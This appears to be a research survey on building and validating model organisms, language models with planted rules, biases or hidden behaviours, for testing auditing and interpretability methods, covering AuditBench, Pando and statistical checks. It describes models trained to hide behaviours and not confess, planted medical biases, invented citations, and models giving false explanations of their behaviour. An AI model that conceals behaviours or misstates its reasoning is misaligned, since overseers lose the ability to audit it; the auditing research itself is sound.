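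If one model is trained on many rules, the prompt must also indicate which rule applies, for example by including a character's name. One task in *Connecting the Dots* has no such cue because it switches between two functions without naming them, so the researchers finetuned separate models for each of ten pairs of functions.

The main advantage of a shared model, besides lower cost, is that the rules can serve as controls for each other. Suppose a model has learned the rules of 20 named car buyers, all based on the same ten fields. If its description of one buyer's rule fits the other 19 equally well, the model is probably describing how people buy cars in general. Differences between training runs can't explain the result, since the model learned all 20 rules in the same run. Plunkett and colleagues also used some rules to test what a model had learned from others. They trained it to report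 the weights in 50 characters' rules, tested it on the other 50, and then swapped the two halves.

Similar checks work across separate models. Shenoy and colleagues kept some of their models out of training for testing, and paired correct descriptions of a model's behaviour with descriptions of unrelated behaviours. But separate models can also pick up the same quirks from training that have nothing to do with the rule. In an early version of AuditBench, some models continued past the end of their answers and made up the user's reply. Sheshadri and colleagues found this in 20.3 percent of the transcripts they checked, almost all from models that had undergone one kind of training against confessing. They traced it to a bug in the training data, fixed the bug and retrained the models.

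### Why the number of rules matters more than the number of prompts

Suppose auditing method A beats method B by 12 points on the leather rule, and 10,000 prompts leave no doubt about it. That is a firm result about one rule. Method A might still lose on the next one, and more prompts about leather can't reveal that. If the advantage varies between rules with standard deviation σ_r, and between prompts for the same rule with standard deviation σ_p, the standard error of the average advantage is

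SE = √(σ_r²/R + σ_p²/(R × P))

where R is the number of rules and P is the number of prompts per rule. More prompts shrink only the second term. With σ_r = 10 points and σ_p = 50 points, five rules with 100 prompts each give a standard error of 5.0 points. Using 10,000 prompts per rule lowers it only to 4.5, while using 20 rules with 100 prompts each lowers it to 2.5.

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench partly because earlier work had only a handful of models, which limited general conclusions. Their 56 models share 14 behaviours, though, so the sample size for conclusions about behaviours in general is 14. Similarly, Pando has only about 20 possible depth-1 rules per setting, so 20 random draws yield about 13 different rules on average.

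A sign test, which counts only how many tasks each method wins, can establish little from a few tasks. If two methods are equally good, each task is like a coin toss, and the probability that one method wins all five tasks is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, where the factor of 2 allows for either method winning. This misses the usual 0.05 threshold, no matter how many prompts each task has. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also uses the sizes of the differences, has the same minimum p-value for five tasks. In the sign test, winning six out of six gives 0.031, but winning five out of six gives 0.22. A method that loses one task can reach the threshold only if there are at least nine tasks in total.

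This calculation assumes the tasks are independent. If two of the six are "prefer the cheaper car" and "prefer the cheaper loan", a method that wins one will probably win the other, so six wins are only slightly stronger evidence than five.

### Matching difficulty

Extra tasks help compare methods only if they are neither too easy nor too hard. Zhong and colleagues compared auditing agents that saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of an interpretability tool. For models trained without explanations, the best tool, which estimates how much each field influenced the answer, improved accuracy by 6.5 points on depth-2 rules. It improved accuracy by only 2.2 points on depth-1 rules, since the agents already got 94.4 percent right without it, and by 3.6 points on depth-4 rules, where every agent was close to chance. A set of mostly depth-1 rules would therefore understate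 how much the tool can help.

Differences in difficulty can also distort a cross-task matrix. Among the six tasks in the smaller of Askin and colleagues' invented settings, the switched answer spread more widely across topics for tasks the model had learned well than for those it had learned poorly. A hard task may therefore look distinct because the model never learned it properly, so designers should check the diagonal cell before reading the rest of the row.

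Designers can measure how many examples the model needs to reach a fixed accuracy on each task, then adjust or replace the outliers. This is better than just giving every task the same number of examples and training steps, which the laziness results show isn't enough. The tasks don't all have to be equally hard. If designers group the rules by depth, as in Pando, they can compare methods on rules of similar difficulty and still see how the results change as the rules get harder.

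## Checking that the trained behaviour is there

Any comparison between planted rules, or between methods for finding them, assumes that the models learned the rules. Training has *installed* a behaviour if the model shows it on inputs that should trigger it, shows it more often than the base model does, and mostly stops showing it when the deciding feature is absent. A tester can check all three conditions by counting answers, without looking inside the model or asking it to explain itself.

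### The target rate and the counterfactual rate

Wang, Bau and Wallace define two rates of the same form, the target rate r and the counterfactual rate r_c:

r(M) = E[1{M(x) ∈ Y(x)}], with x drawn from D_trig

r_c(M) = E[1{M(x) ∈ Y(x)}], with x drawn from D_cf

M(x) is the model's answer to input x, and Y(x) is the set of answers that count as showing the behaviour. 1{…} is 1 if the answer is in that set and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over the inputs. The rates r and r_c differ only in their inputs, which come from D_trig for r and D_cf for r_c. D_trig contains inputs with the deciding feature, and D_cf contains matched inputs without it. For the car model, r is the share of leather cars that get a yes, and r_c is the share that still get a yes after the tester changes leather to cloth.

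Here are three invented car models, with all rates in percent:

| Car model | r before training | r after | r_c before | r_c after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned the leather rule | 50 | 96 | 50 | 4 |
| Learned to say yes to everything | 50 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Preferred leather all along | 94 | 96 | 6 | 5 |

We can detect a model that says yes to everything from r_c after training, but we need the rates from before training to detect a model that already preferred leather.

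One number can combine the four rates:

[r(M) − r_c(M)] − [r(M₀) − r_c(M₀)]

where M₀ is the base model. This measures how much training increased the effect of the deciding feature on the answer. It is 92 points for the model that learned the rule, 0 for the one that always says yes, and 3 for the one that already preferred leather.

Real cases are less clear-cut. Wang, Bau and Wallace planted three biases in Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight chat model, using multiple-choice medical questions. The models learned to favour aggressive treatment for young patients, low doses for Asian patients, and a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women. The test for each bias had 50 questions about patients in the group and 50 about patients outside it. These are the base model's rates, with the average rates after DPO for comparison:

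| Planted bias | Base r | Base r_c | r after DPO | r_c after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young: aggressive treatment | 29.6 | 22.8 | 62.7 | 33.7 |
| Asian: low dose | 25.6 | 24.4 | 64.7 | 26.0 |
| Woman: rheumatoid arthritis | 4.4 | 2.4 | 85.7 | 2.3 |

The base model already picked the "biased" answer for about a quarter of the age and race questions, as expected, since the most aggressive treatment or the lowest dose is sometimes correct. So an r of 63 percent for the age bias overstates the effect of training on that bias. The rate rose by 33 points for young patients but also by 11 points for everyone else, so about a third of the increase was a general shift towards aggressive treatment. This problem doesn't affect the race and gender biases, for which r_c hardly moved.

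The researchers counted a bias as installed if r was at least 60 percent and r_c at most 30 percent. For the gender bias, which was easier to plant, they required 75 and 5 percent. Only 163 of the 603 models they trained or merged passed. A well-chosen recipe would probably fail less often, since a sweep over training settings always includes some bad ones, but researchers still can't assume that training has installed a bias. With 50 questions, a measured rate of 60 percent also has a margin of error of about 14 points, so picking the passers out of hundreds of candidates favours models that got lucky. Retesting the passers on new questions would fix this.

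A low r can be misleading too. DPO can make both the preferred and rejected answers less likely, as long as the gap between them grows. Wang, Bau and Wallace therefore added a term that directly rewards the preferred answer. Without it, the average r for the age bias was 17.3 percent, lower than the base model's, and 43.3 percent of the responses contained no readable answer. Models trained with high learning rates repeated a single token or stopped after a few words, while those trained with low rates wrote normally but hadn't learned the bias. Both groups had a low r, so testers should report the share of unreadable answers next to it.

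### The audit of AuditBench

In February 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues released the 56 main AuditBench models, all built on Llama 3.3 70B. They installed each of the 14 behaviours in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained each resulting model not to confess, again in two ways. They also released versions built on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B.

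To check that each behaviour was installed, they generated 50 scenarios that should bring it out. A language model scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appeared, and they counted the share that scored 5 or more, which is r in the notation above. Every trained Llama model had a higher r than the base Llama model. They didn't measure r_c, because they had no scenarios in which the behaviour should be absent. Exceeding the base model's r is also a weak test, since a rise from 10 to 15 percent would pass.

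Kane and colleagues set a higher bar in November 2026. They wanted models with a clearly present behaviour on which to try limited-parameter finetuning, so they screened 13 of the Qwen models. They preregistered two criteria, meaning that they fixed them before seeing the results:

- the model shows the behaviour on more than 50 percent of the prompts that should trigger it;
- the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for its gain over Qwen3-14B is above 20 percentage points.

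Only 7 of the 13 models passed. They included the models that withhold help when a user might harm animals, invent citations on AI safety, and give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The 6 that failed included those trained to flatter users, to defer to users who are wrong, and to favour Russian interests in policy discussions.

Preregistering the thresholds matters here because the researchers needed suitable models for their main experiment. If they had chosen the thresholds afterwards, they could have picked values that admitted whichever models gave the best results.

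The other six models may still have their behaviours. A model can fail because it seldom shows the behaviour or because Qwen3-14B often shows it too, which is plausible for something like flattery. The two teams also measured slightly different things. Sheshadri and colleagues describe the flattery model as one that flatters the user sensibly and appropriately, but the judge in the later audit looked for unwarranted praise of poor work in place of honest criticism. A model that compliments the user and then lists the faults fits the original description but would get a low score from this judge. Similarly, the pro-Russian model is supposed to have a subtle preference, while the judge looked for a conclusion or framing that favours Russia. Given the audit's results, anyone using these six models should first check that they show the behaviour under the measure they plan to use.

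Neither criterion involves r_c, so a model that praised everybody's plans could have passed as one that favours Anthropic. Kane and colleagues did write matched prompts without the trigger, but these vary in how well they isolate it. For the model that favours Anthropic researchers, both prompts ask for feedback on the same flawed evaluation plan and differ only in whether the user works at Anthropic or OpenAI. If the model praises the plan only for the Anthropic user, the employer must be the cause. For the model that defends the dignity of objects, one prompt insults a flickering desk lamp and threatens to throw it in a dumpster, while the other politely asks what to do with an old guitar. A model that defends only the lamp could be reacting to the insults, the threat or something about lamps.

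### How many prompts the check needs

Suppose a trained model shows a behaviour on 70 of 100 prompts and the base model on 40 of 100. The trained model is well above 50 percent, and its gain is 30 points. The lower end of the 95 percent interval for that gain is approximately

30 − 1.96 × √(70 × 30/100 + 40 × 60/100) = 30 − 1.96 × 6.7 ≈ 17 points

so the model fails the second criterion. With the same rates on 400 prompts each, the standard error halves to about 3.4 points, the lower end rises to about 23, and the model passes. The break-even point is around 175 prompts each. Kane and colleagues used a bootstrap instead of this formula. They resampled each model's answers at random 5,000 times and computed the interval from the resulting gains, which gives almost the same answer at these sample sizes.

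A model that fails may therefore have the behaviour to a sufficient degree but have been tested on too few prompts to show it. Putting the threshold on the lower bound makes that mistake more likely but lets fewer weak models through. This trade-off is sensible when the models that pass will serve as known positives in another experiment. The prompts also have to be different from each other. Sampling four answers to each of 100 prompts gives 400 answers, but a model that reliably fails on certain prompts will fail on them all four times.

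Pairing the two models' answers can reduce the number of prompts needed. The formula assumes the answers are unrelated, but both models usually answer the same prompts, and a prompt that brings out the behaviour in one often does so in the other. In the extreme case, the trained model shows the behaviour on all 40 prompts where the base model did, plus 30 more. The standard error of the gain is then 4.6 points instead of 6.7, and the lower end of the interval is 21 points, so 100 prompts would be enough for the model to pass. A preregistration should therefore state both the threshold and how the researchers will compute the interval.

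### What else the training changed

A model can have the right r and r_c and still be a poor test subject because training damaged it. Wang, Bau and Wallace therefore check four other properties, each relative to the base model:

- Knowledge is accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.
- Chat quality is the score a language-model judge gives on MT-Bench, a set of conversational tasks.
- For naturalness of reasoning, a judge sees a few worked solutions to school maths problems from each model, then guesses which model wrote a new one. If it guesses right with frequency d, the score is 2(1 − d), which is 1 when the judge can only guess at random.
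- For naturalness of activations, the researchers average the difference between the two models' internal activations over 10,000 ordinary web passages and decode it into words. The score is the share of those words that have nothing to do with the planted behaviour.

They compared 80 of the original Pando car models with their own DPO versions, each of which also had to reach 95 percent accuracy. Averaged over the four rule depths, the scores as a percentage of the base model's were:

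| Measure | Original SFT models | DPO retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 97 | 98 |
| Chat quality | 86 | 94 |
| Naturalness of reasoning | 47 | 88 |
| Naturalness of activations | 99 | 99 |

The SFT models were nearly undamaged on tests of knowledge, but the judge could pick out their reasoning about 77 percent of the time. The damage to chat quality also grew with the complexity of the rule, from about 10 percent at depth 1 to 20 percent at depth 4. This complicates any study of whether complex rules are harder to state, because the models with the most complex rules are also the worst at conversation.

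Adding ordinary data to the training mix didn't solve the problem here. Wang, Bau and Wallace tested three car models that Zhong and colleagues had released after training them on a blend of car listings and general chat data. These models lost 19 to 23 percent of their chat quality, and the judge recognised their reasoning at least 97 percent of the time. In the medical models, mixing in chat data made reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. One chat dataset was full of formatted lists, and models trained on it put bullet points in 11.1 percent of their maths solutions, compared with 1.5 percent for the base model.

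The remedy that did help was to merge the trained model back towards the base model. The merged weights are a weighted average,

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW_trained

where W₀ holds the base model's weights and q is between 0 and 1. With a LoRA adapter, this just multiplies the adapter's contribution by q, so it needs no further training. For one model with the age bias, r was as high at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, and r_c was unchanged. At q = 0.6 and below, r fell under the 60 percent threshold. Meanwhile, medical accuracy and naturalness of reasoning moved back towards the base model's levels. Merged models had the best combined score for all three biases, though the improvement over plain DPO was small (from 0.958 to 0.970 for age and less for the others).

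The bias probably survives a modest reduction because r measures only which option the model picks. If training made the biased option much more likely than the others, 80 percent of that change may still leave it the most likely. An unchanged r therefore doesn't guarantee that the bias is as strong as before, and researchers who merge a model should repeat any other tests they care about.

The damage's effect on later tests is less certain. Wang, Bau and Wallace gave agents various interpretability tools and asked them to work out the car models' rules. The logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words, clearly helped more on models whose knowledge and chat quality had recovered most. For most of the other tools, there was no reliable relationship between recovery and how much the tool helped. In the medical models, the direction of the relationship depended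 on the bias. Better medical accuracy went with more visible signs of the race bias, and better chat quality with fewer signs of the gender bias. The researchers acknowledge that these are all correlations. The results justify reporting the damage, but not correcting for it with a formula.

Researchers also disagree about how damaged the existing models are. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that many released models, including AuditBench's, keep most of their knowledge but follow instructions less well and have less consistent preferences. One Qwen model from AuditBench used its reasoning format correctly only 56 percent of the time, down from 100 percent. The Qwen models trained on invented documents mentioned the fictional company or AI system from those documents in 15.2 percent of 18,584 texts. An AuditBench researcher replied that the team had trained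 the Qwen models without reasoning and in a different format, which probably accounts for the broken reasoning. Another commenter argued that we should expect a model trained into an unusual character to follow instructions less well.

Both replies are somewhat convincing, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that three of their Llama models kept 95.4 percent of the base model's performance on instruction-following tests. The leaks are harder to dismiss. In a sample of 300, 41 percent had no connection to the prompt, and about half of those also described the model's hidden behaviour as documented fact. An auditor who reads such a text has found a piece of the training data. A model that had acquired the same behaviour in some other way wouldn't contain it.

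### Equal rates, different internals

Two models that show a behaviour equally often may not be equivalent test subjects. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) installed three harmless quirks in models with about a billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the military came up. They used seven training recipes for each quirk. Six finetuned a finished chat model with SFT on conversations, SFT on invented documents, or DPO, each with or without unrelated data. The seventh repeated the DPO stage of the base model's own training with the quirk worked into the original data.

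They adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data so that all recipes for a quirk produced it about equally often. On new prompts, nearly all the models showed the quirk at a rate within 6 percentage points of the model from the seventh recipe. On unrelated prompts, the quirks appeared in 0.14 percent of responses on average and never in more than 1 percent. Judged by r and r_c, the models were well matched.

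The researchers then tried to discover each quirk with tools that read or modify a model's activations. Success still varied widely between recipes, and the recipe that made one quirk easiest to discover often didn't do the same for another. The seventh recipe tended to produce models whose quirks were among the hardest to discover. Retraining the cake models with the data in a different order barely changed the results, so chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain the gaps between recipes, at least for that quirk.

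Distillation made an even bigger difference. The researchers trained a new "student" model, from a different family, on text written by a model with the quirk. One of their tools, an activation oracle, is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. It led to the right quirk 41.1 percent of the time for the original models and 16.3 percent for the students, again at matched rates. For students of DPO models, the figure was only 5.6 percent. The researchers suggest that the original models learned from stylistically unnatural data, which left a mark on their activations, whereas a student learns the quirk only from its teacher's ordinary writing.

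Matching the rates didn't make the models' behaviour identical either. For some of the submarine models, an investigator could partly guess the quirk from ordinary responses on other topics, so the researchers excluded those models from the main results. A tolerance of 6 points on either side also allows the rates for two recipes to differ by up to 12 points. The models were small and their quirks harmless, so the size of the effect may be quite different for other models and quirks. Still, a result about how readable a planted rule is remains evidence about only one recipe until someone repeats it with others.

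Szablewski and colleagues recommend that researchers match the rate across the models they compare and report it as a minimum standard. They note that AuditBench did not do this. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on documents were easier to audit than those trained on conversations, but part of that difference could come from how strongly each group shows its trained behaviour.

### Comparing SFT, DPO and RL

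The same problem arises when researchers ask which training method makes a model more aware of what it learned. Suppose they train one copy of the car model with SFT and another with RL, then ask each copy which fact decides its answers. In this invented example, accuracy is the share of right verdicts on a test with equal numbers of leather and cloth cars, which equals (r + 1 − r_c)/2 when r and r_c are fractions:

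| Training updates | SFT: accuracy | SFT: names leather | RL: accuracy | RL: names leather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 75% | 30% | 60% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 60% | 75% | 45% |
| 2,000 | 97% | 65% | 95% | 75% |

After 1,000 updates, the SFT model names the rule 60 percent of the time and the RL model 45 percent, but the SFT model has also learned the rule much better by then. At equal accuracy, the RL model names the rule more often, by 45 percent to 30 when both are 75 percent accurate and by 75 percent to 60 when both are 95 percent accurate. Comparing the models only after 1,000 updates would therefore have given the wrong ranking.

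Giving each method the same number of examples or updates therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Wang, Bau and Wallace began retraining the car models with DPO using the same budget and learning rate as for SFT. With these settings, all 20 depth-1 models reached 95 percent accuracy, but only 7 of the 20 depth-4 models did, and the rest had to be tuned one by one. Had they kept the same settings throughout, they would have compared SFT models that had learned their rules with DPO models that often hadn't. RL adds a further complication because it gives feedback only on answers the model produces. Learning that an answer is wrong identifies the right one when there are two possible answers, but leaves nine candidates when there are ten.

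Researchers can deal with this by saving checkpoints during training and comparing the ones with equal r and r_c. They need enough prompts to show that the rates are close, since finding no significant difference in a small test is weak evidence of that. If two models each score 70 percent on 100 prompts, the true rates could still differ by 13 points. Narrowing that to 5 points takes about 650 prompts per model. A shared minimum such as 95 percent is a looser form of matching, because one model may have barely reached it while the other was trained well past it.

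Matching methods on accuracy may require different learning rates and amounts of data, so any remaining difference should be attributed to the whole training recipe rather than to SFT or RL alone. Matching can also hide failures. If one method installs the rule in 9 out of 10 runs and another in 2 out of 10, comparing only the successful runs leaves out the most important difference between the methods, so the report should include the pass rates.

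Researchers can instead report the whole learning curve, plotting the share of correct statements against accuracy for every checkpoint. Readers can then compare the methods at any accuracy level and see whether one is ahead throughout or only late in training. This also works when no single level suits both methods, provided that their accuracies overlap somewhere. If RL never gets past 75 percent and the SFT model was already at 90 by its first checkpoint, researchers can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of having learned more, and they need earlier SFT checkpoints or a longer RL run.

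## Checking that it is the intended rule

A model can pass the installation check and still have the wrong rule. Suppose 95 percent of leather cars cost more than $40,000, and a model buys only cars that have leather and cost more than $40,000. Its target rate is 95 percent because it buys that share of the leather cars, and its counterfactual rate is 0 because it buys none of them once the tester swaps leather for cloth. The model passes even though it turns down every leather car that costs $40,000 or less.

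Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, distinguished behaviour that fits a rule from behaviour that the rule guides. A rule fits any behaviour it describes truly, but guides only behaviour it helps cause. In his example, boys at two Danish schools learn English from different grammars that allow exactly the same sentences. The boys end up sounding alike, and both grammars fit what every boy says, but each grammar guides only the half who learned it.

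Here, a model *fits* the hidden rule if its answers match the rule on ordinary inputs, and *follows* it if they also match on inputs where rival rules give different answers. High accuracy on ordinary inputs shows only that the model fits the rule. Quine counted behaviour as guided by a rule only if the person could state it, which is too strict for hidden-rule tasks because stating the rule is a separate question. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) reports that models learned to sort objects by logical rules about as well as people do, but cautions that they may have approximated the rules without using anything like "and" or "or".

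### Building a conflict set

A *conflict set* contains only inputs on which the hidden rule and a rival rule give different answers. If the hidden rule depends on leather and the rival on price, the set consists of leather cars at $40,000 or less and cloth cars above $40,000. A model that uses price scores 95 percent on an ordinary test and 0 percent on the conflict set.

To build the set, the tester writes both rules as functions, generates a large number of cars and keeps those on which the functions disagree. The two kinds of conflicting car need separate scores. These are the scores, in percent, for five possible policies, assuming that half of all cars have leather and half cost more than $40,000:

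| The model buys cars that | Ordinary test | Cheap leather cars | Expensive cloth cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| have leather | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| cost over $40,000 | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| have leather and cost over $40,000 | 97.5 | 0 | 100 |
| have leather or cost over $40,000 | 97.5 | 100 | 0 |
| cost $40,000 or less | 5 | 100 | 100 |

A single average over the conflict set would be 50 percent for both the "and" policy and the "or" policy. The tester also still needs the ordinary test, because every leather car in the conflict set is cheap, so a model that just buys cheap cars gets a perfect score there (last row).

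With natural data, designers can create the correlation by filtering and use the rejected examples as the conflict set. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) does this with restaurant reviews. In the 4,038 training reviews, the positive ones mention ambiance and the negative ones don't. The 4,279 test reviews break this pattern.

Models that look identical on ordinary inputs can differ completely on a conflict set. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as true or false. The true strings were properly nested, as in "(())", so they had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The false strings had unequal numbers, so they weren't properly nested. A model could get every label right by counting the brackets or by checking the nesting. The conflict set had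 1,000 strings with equal numbers but bad nesting, such as ")(", which the two rules label differently.

All the models reached at least 99 percent accuracy on ordinary strings. On the conflict set, one group scored close to 0 percent, which is consistent with a counting rule, and another scored high, which is consistent with a nesting rule. Models with two or three layers could end up in either group, depending on the training settings and the random seed. A conflict-set result therefore applies only to the trained model that was tested, and a copy retrained on the same data needs its own test.

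A third group of models followed a rule that nobody had designed: answer "true" if the first bracket is an opening one. This rule gets half of the false cases wrong on ordinary strings, so the models can't have been relying on it there. Li and colleagues suspect that it was left over from early in training, and that later training suppressed it only for ordinary strings. If so, a model's wrong answers on a conflict set don't always show which rule produces its right answers elsewhere. Testers can reduce this risk by keeping the conflicting inputs as ordinary as possible in every other way, for instance by using the usual templates and a normal range of prices.

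### Changing one field at a time

A conflict set can only rule out rival rules that the tester thought to list. Changing one field at a time needs no such list, as long as the fields are known. The tester records the verdict on a car, changes one field while leaving the other nine alone, and records the verdict again, repeating this for each field and many cars. A field's *flip rate* is the share of cars whose verdict changes when that field is changed. For a model that follows the leather rule, the flip rate is 100 percent for the interior and 0 for every other field.

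For numerical fields, the tester has to try several values, because raising the price from $30,000 to $35,000 won't cross a threshold at $40,000. Testing values across the whole range also shows where the threshold is.

The flip rate is 50 percent for both interior and price whether the model buys only expensive leather cars (the "and" policy) or any car that is expensive or has leather (the "or" policy). But changing the interior changes the decision only for expensive cars under the "and" policy and only for cheap ones under the "or" policy. Testing one car is therefore never enough, because the result for that car can mislead. Under the "or" policy, for example, the model still buys an expensive leather car after the tester switches it to cloth, which could make the interior seem irrelevant.

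A proposed rule can predict most of a model's decisions and still use the wrong fields. Wang, Bau and Wallace ran an auditing agent five times on a Pando car model whose rule used fuel economy, interior and horsepower. Three of the agent's five rules relied mainly on interior and price. Those three predicted between 76 and 87 percent of the model's verdicts on new cars, even though the true rule did not use price. Varying only the price of a few dozen cars would have exposed the mistake, because the verdict would almost never have changed.

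The tester can also rephrase a listing without changing any facts, to see whether the verdict depends on the wording. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* counts a model as having learned a task only if its answers stay the same after such changes to the prompt.

### ArticulateRules

Free text has no list of fields to change, so *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, May 2024) alters the text in many different ways. It tests GPT-3 and GPT-4 because most of the work was done by June 2023.

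Their dataset, ArticulateRules, has 29 *rule functions*, templates such as "contains the word W", "does not start with the word W" and "repeats the word W and contains a digit". Filling in the words gives a rule. Each input is a string of five lowercase words or digits, and its label is "True" or "False". In the finetuning experiments, each prompt showed 32 labelled strings followed by a new one to label. Finetuning therefore taught GPT-3 to apply whatever rule the examples in the prompt followed, whereas each Pando model has one rule in its weights.

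Ordinary strings don't fully specify even a simple rule. For example, they don't show whether "DOG" satisfies the rule "contains the word 'dog'". The researchers therefore added 15 kinds of adversarial input. Some replace the key word with a synonym, a misspelling or a translation. Others change its capitalization, split it with a space or surround it with formatting marks. One kind replaces the whole string with an instruction to label it "True".

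Before finetuning, GPT-3 exceeded 90 percent accuracy on only 5 of the 29 rule functions. Different prompts, more examples and written-out reasoning made no significant difference. Finetuning on 300 ordinary examples raised the number to 20, and the researchers continued with ten rules on which the model made no mistakes. But on the strings that told it to answer "True", it still scored 0 percent for most of these rules, presumably because it followed the instruction. Finetuning on another 500 examples, this time adversarial, raised its accuracy above 90 percent on both ordinary and adversarial inputs for all ten rules.

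That last test used kinds of adversarial input that the model had seen in training. For a harder test, the researchers left one kind out of training and tested the model on it. They did this for each of the three kinds that had fooled GPT-3 most often. The model exceeded 90 percent on all ten rules for embedded instructions, but on only six for inserted spaces and three for formatting marks.

For most of the ten rules, the model's answers departed from the intended rule on at least one unfamiliar kind of input. Some of these failures may be due to the task. The labelled strings in these prompts were all ordinary, so they didn't show whether "*dog*" should count as "dog".

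The researchers then asked the model trained on every kind of adversarial input to state its rules. It got none right in 200 attempts across the ten rule functions. When it had to choose between a correct and an incorrect description, it was right more than half the time for six of the rules, but only 8 percent of the time for "does not start with the word W", which is much worse than guessing. Training it on correct statements of the other nine rules before testing it on the tenth raised its score above 0 percent for three rules, with a best score of 40 percent. It often named the right word but stated the wrong rule.

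The model may have followed a different rule from the intended one and described it correctly. The researchers therefore accepted any statement that matched the model's behaviour on a wide range of inputs. They read hundreds of statements and never found a correct one that differed from the intended rule.

They also acknowledge that some rival rules would pass all their tests, much like the lighthouse rule for cars. Their example is "contains the word 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", the second being a made-up word. In practice, they aimed to get as close as feasible to the known rule, for example with at least 90 percent accuracy on held-out kinds of adversarial input. That standard seems sensible, but only three of their ten rules met it for formatting marks. The zero for articulation is convincing evidence about those three rules and somewhat weaker evidence about the rest.

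Later models do better when the examples are in the prompt. GPT-4, without finetuning, correctly stated 72 percent of the rules from the three rule functions it classified best, compared with 7 percent for GPT-3 on its own best three. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested 18 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 altered versions of questions about health, business and ethics. Reading a model's explanation of its answer improved predictions of its answers to altered versions of the question by 11 to 37 percent on a normalised scale. Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were badly misleading. These models weren't given a known rule to follow, so the study can measure how much the explanations help predict answers but can't check them against the actual rule.

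Models can still fail to explain correctly how they do a task they have learned. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* describes models that learned to sort lists, look up facts in two steps, and play chess and a grid game, all without writing out any reasoning. When asked to explain their moves, they made up incorrect reasons.

### Using the rule for something else

Quine thought that evidence for one of two equivalent grammars over the other would have to come from something other than a speaker's judgments of sentences, such as which transformations or inferences the speaker accepts. Researchers can apply the same idea to hidden-rule tasks by asking a model to use its rule in a way it never practised.

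A test could give the car model its listings as a table, or ask it to choose between two cars. It could also ask the model to work backwards from a listing's verdict to fill in a missing interior. Or it could combine the rule with another one, by asking the model to pick a car for a buyer who has the same taste but drives only diesels. Treutlein and colleagues gave their models similar tests, including inverting and composing the unnamed functions. Success at any of these is strong evidence that the model learned the rule.

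Failure is much weaker evidence, because finetuning often produces narrow learning. For example, a model may learn a fact in one direction but be unable to use it in the other. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) compares models given the same made-up information through finetuning or in the prompt. Models generally used the information more flexibly when it was in the prompt, although finetuned models managed some reversals when the facts belonged to a larger structure. According to *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026), earlier work had found that models couldn't make such reversals even when they reasoned step by step.

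One explanation, from *Latent learning* (2025), is that training teaches a model what the training task requires but may not make other information in the same data available for a different task later. For example, training a car model only on verdicts does not require it to learn how to infer an interior from a verdict. Putting the original text back into the prompt can help.

Sometimes the model has the information but can't recall it when the prompt format is unfamiliar. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes a small model that learned facts about a set of subjects in pretraining. After finetuning on a new prompt format with some of the subjects, it could also recall facts about the rest in that format. The finetuning hadn't taught it anything about those other subjects, so it must have learned how to recall facts it already knew in the new format.

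If the car model fails in the new format, the tester can train it briefly on that format with unrelated rules, then test it on the leather rule again. If it now succeeds, it had already learned the leather rule before the extra training.

The pattern of errors can also help show whether the model learned the wrong rule. Given a cheap leather car and an expensive cloth one, a model that prefers expensive cars will pick the cloth car almost every time, which is evidence of a wrong rule. A model that can't use its rule in this format will choose roughly as the base model does, which is not. The tester should also repeat the question with the leather rule stated in the prompt. If the model still chooses badly, it has trouble comparing cars, whichever rule it learned.

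*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) uses errors in this way. A model trained on planetary orbits predicted trajectories accurately. When the researchers adapted it to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with the task. A model that had learned one wrong law should have produced the same law each time. The researchers concluded that the model had learned different shortcuts for different tasks.

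### Looking inside the model

An alternative to these tests is to look for the rule in the model's internals with interpretability tools. To find out whether these tools help, researchers have to deal with what Zhong and colleagues call the *elicitation confounder*. If an auditor could have discovered the rule just by asking the model, then success with an interpretability tool doesn't show that the tool found anything. It may only have been another way to elicit the rule from the model.

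Their proof makes this precise. Let D be the decisions the auditor has seen, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new car and Y the model's verdict on it. The tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

√(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I is the information, in nats, that W provides about Y beyond what D, V and X already provide. If it provides none, the gain is zero. If it provides 0.02 nats, the gain is at most 10 percentage points.

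This is why Pando's 720 models are split equally between those trained to give no explanation, a true one or a false one. An auditing agent saw ten randomly chosen decisions, usually with the output of one tool, and wrote down a rule. A second agent used that rule to predict the model's verdicts on 90 other inputs. These are the average percentages it got right:

| What the agent saw besides ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
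|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

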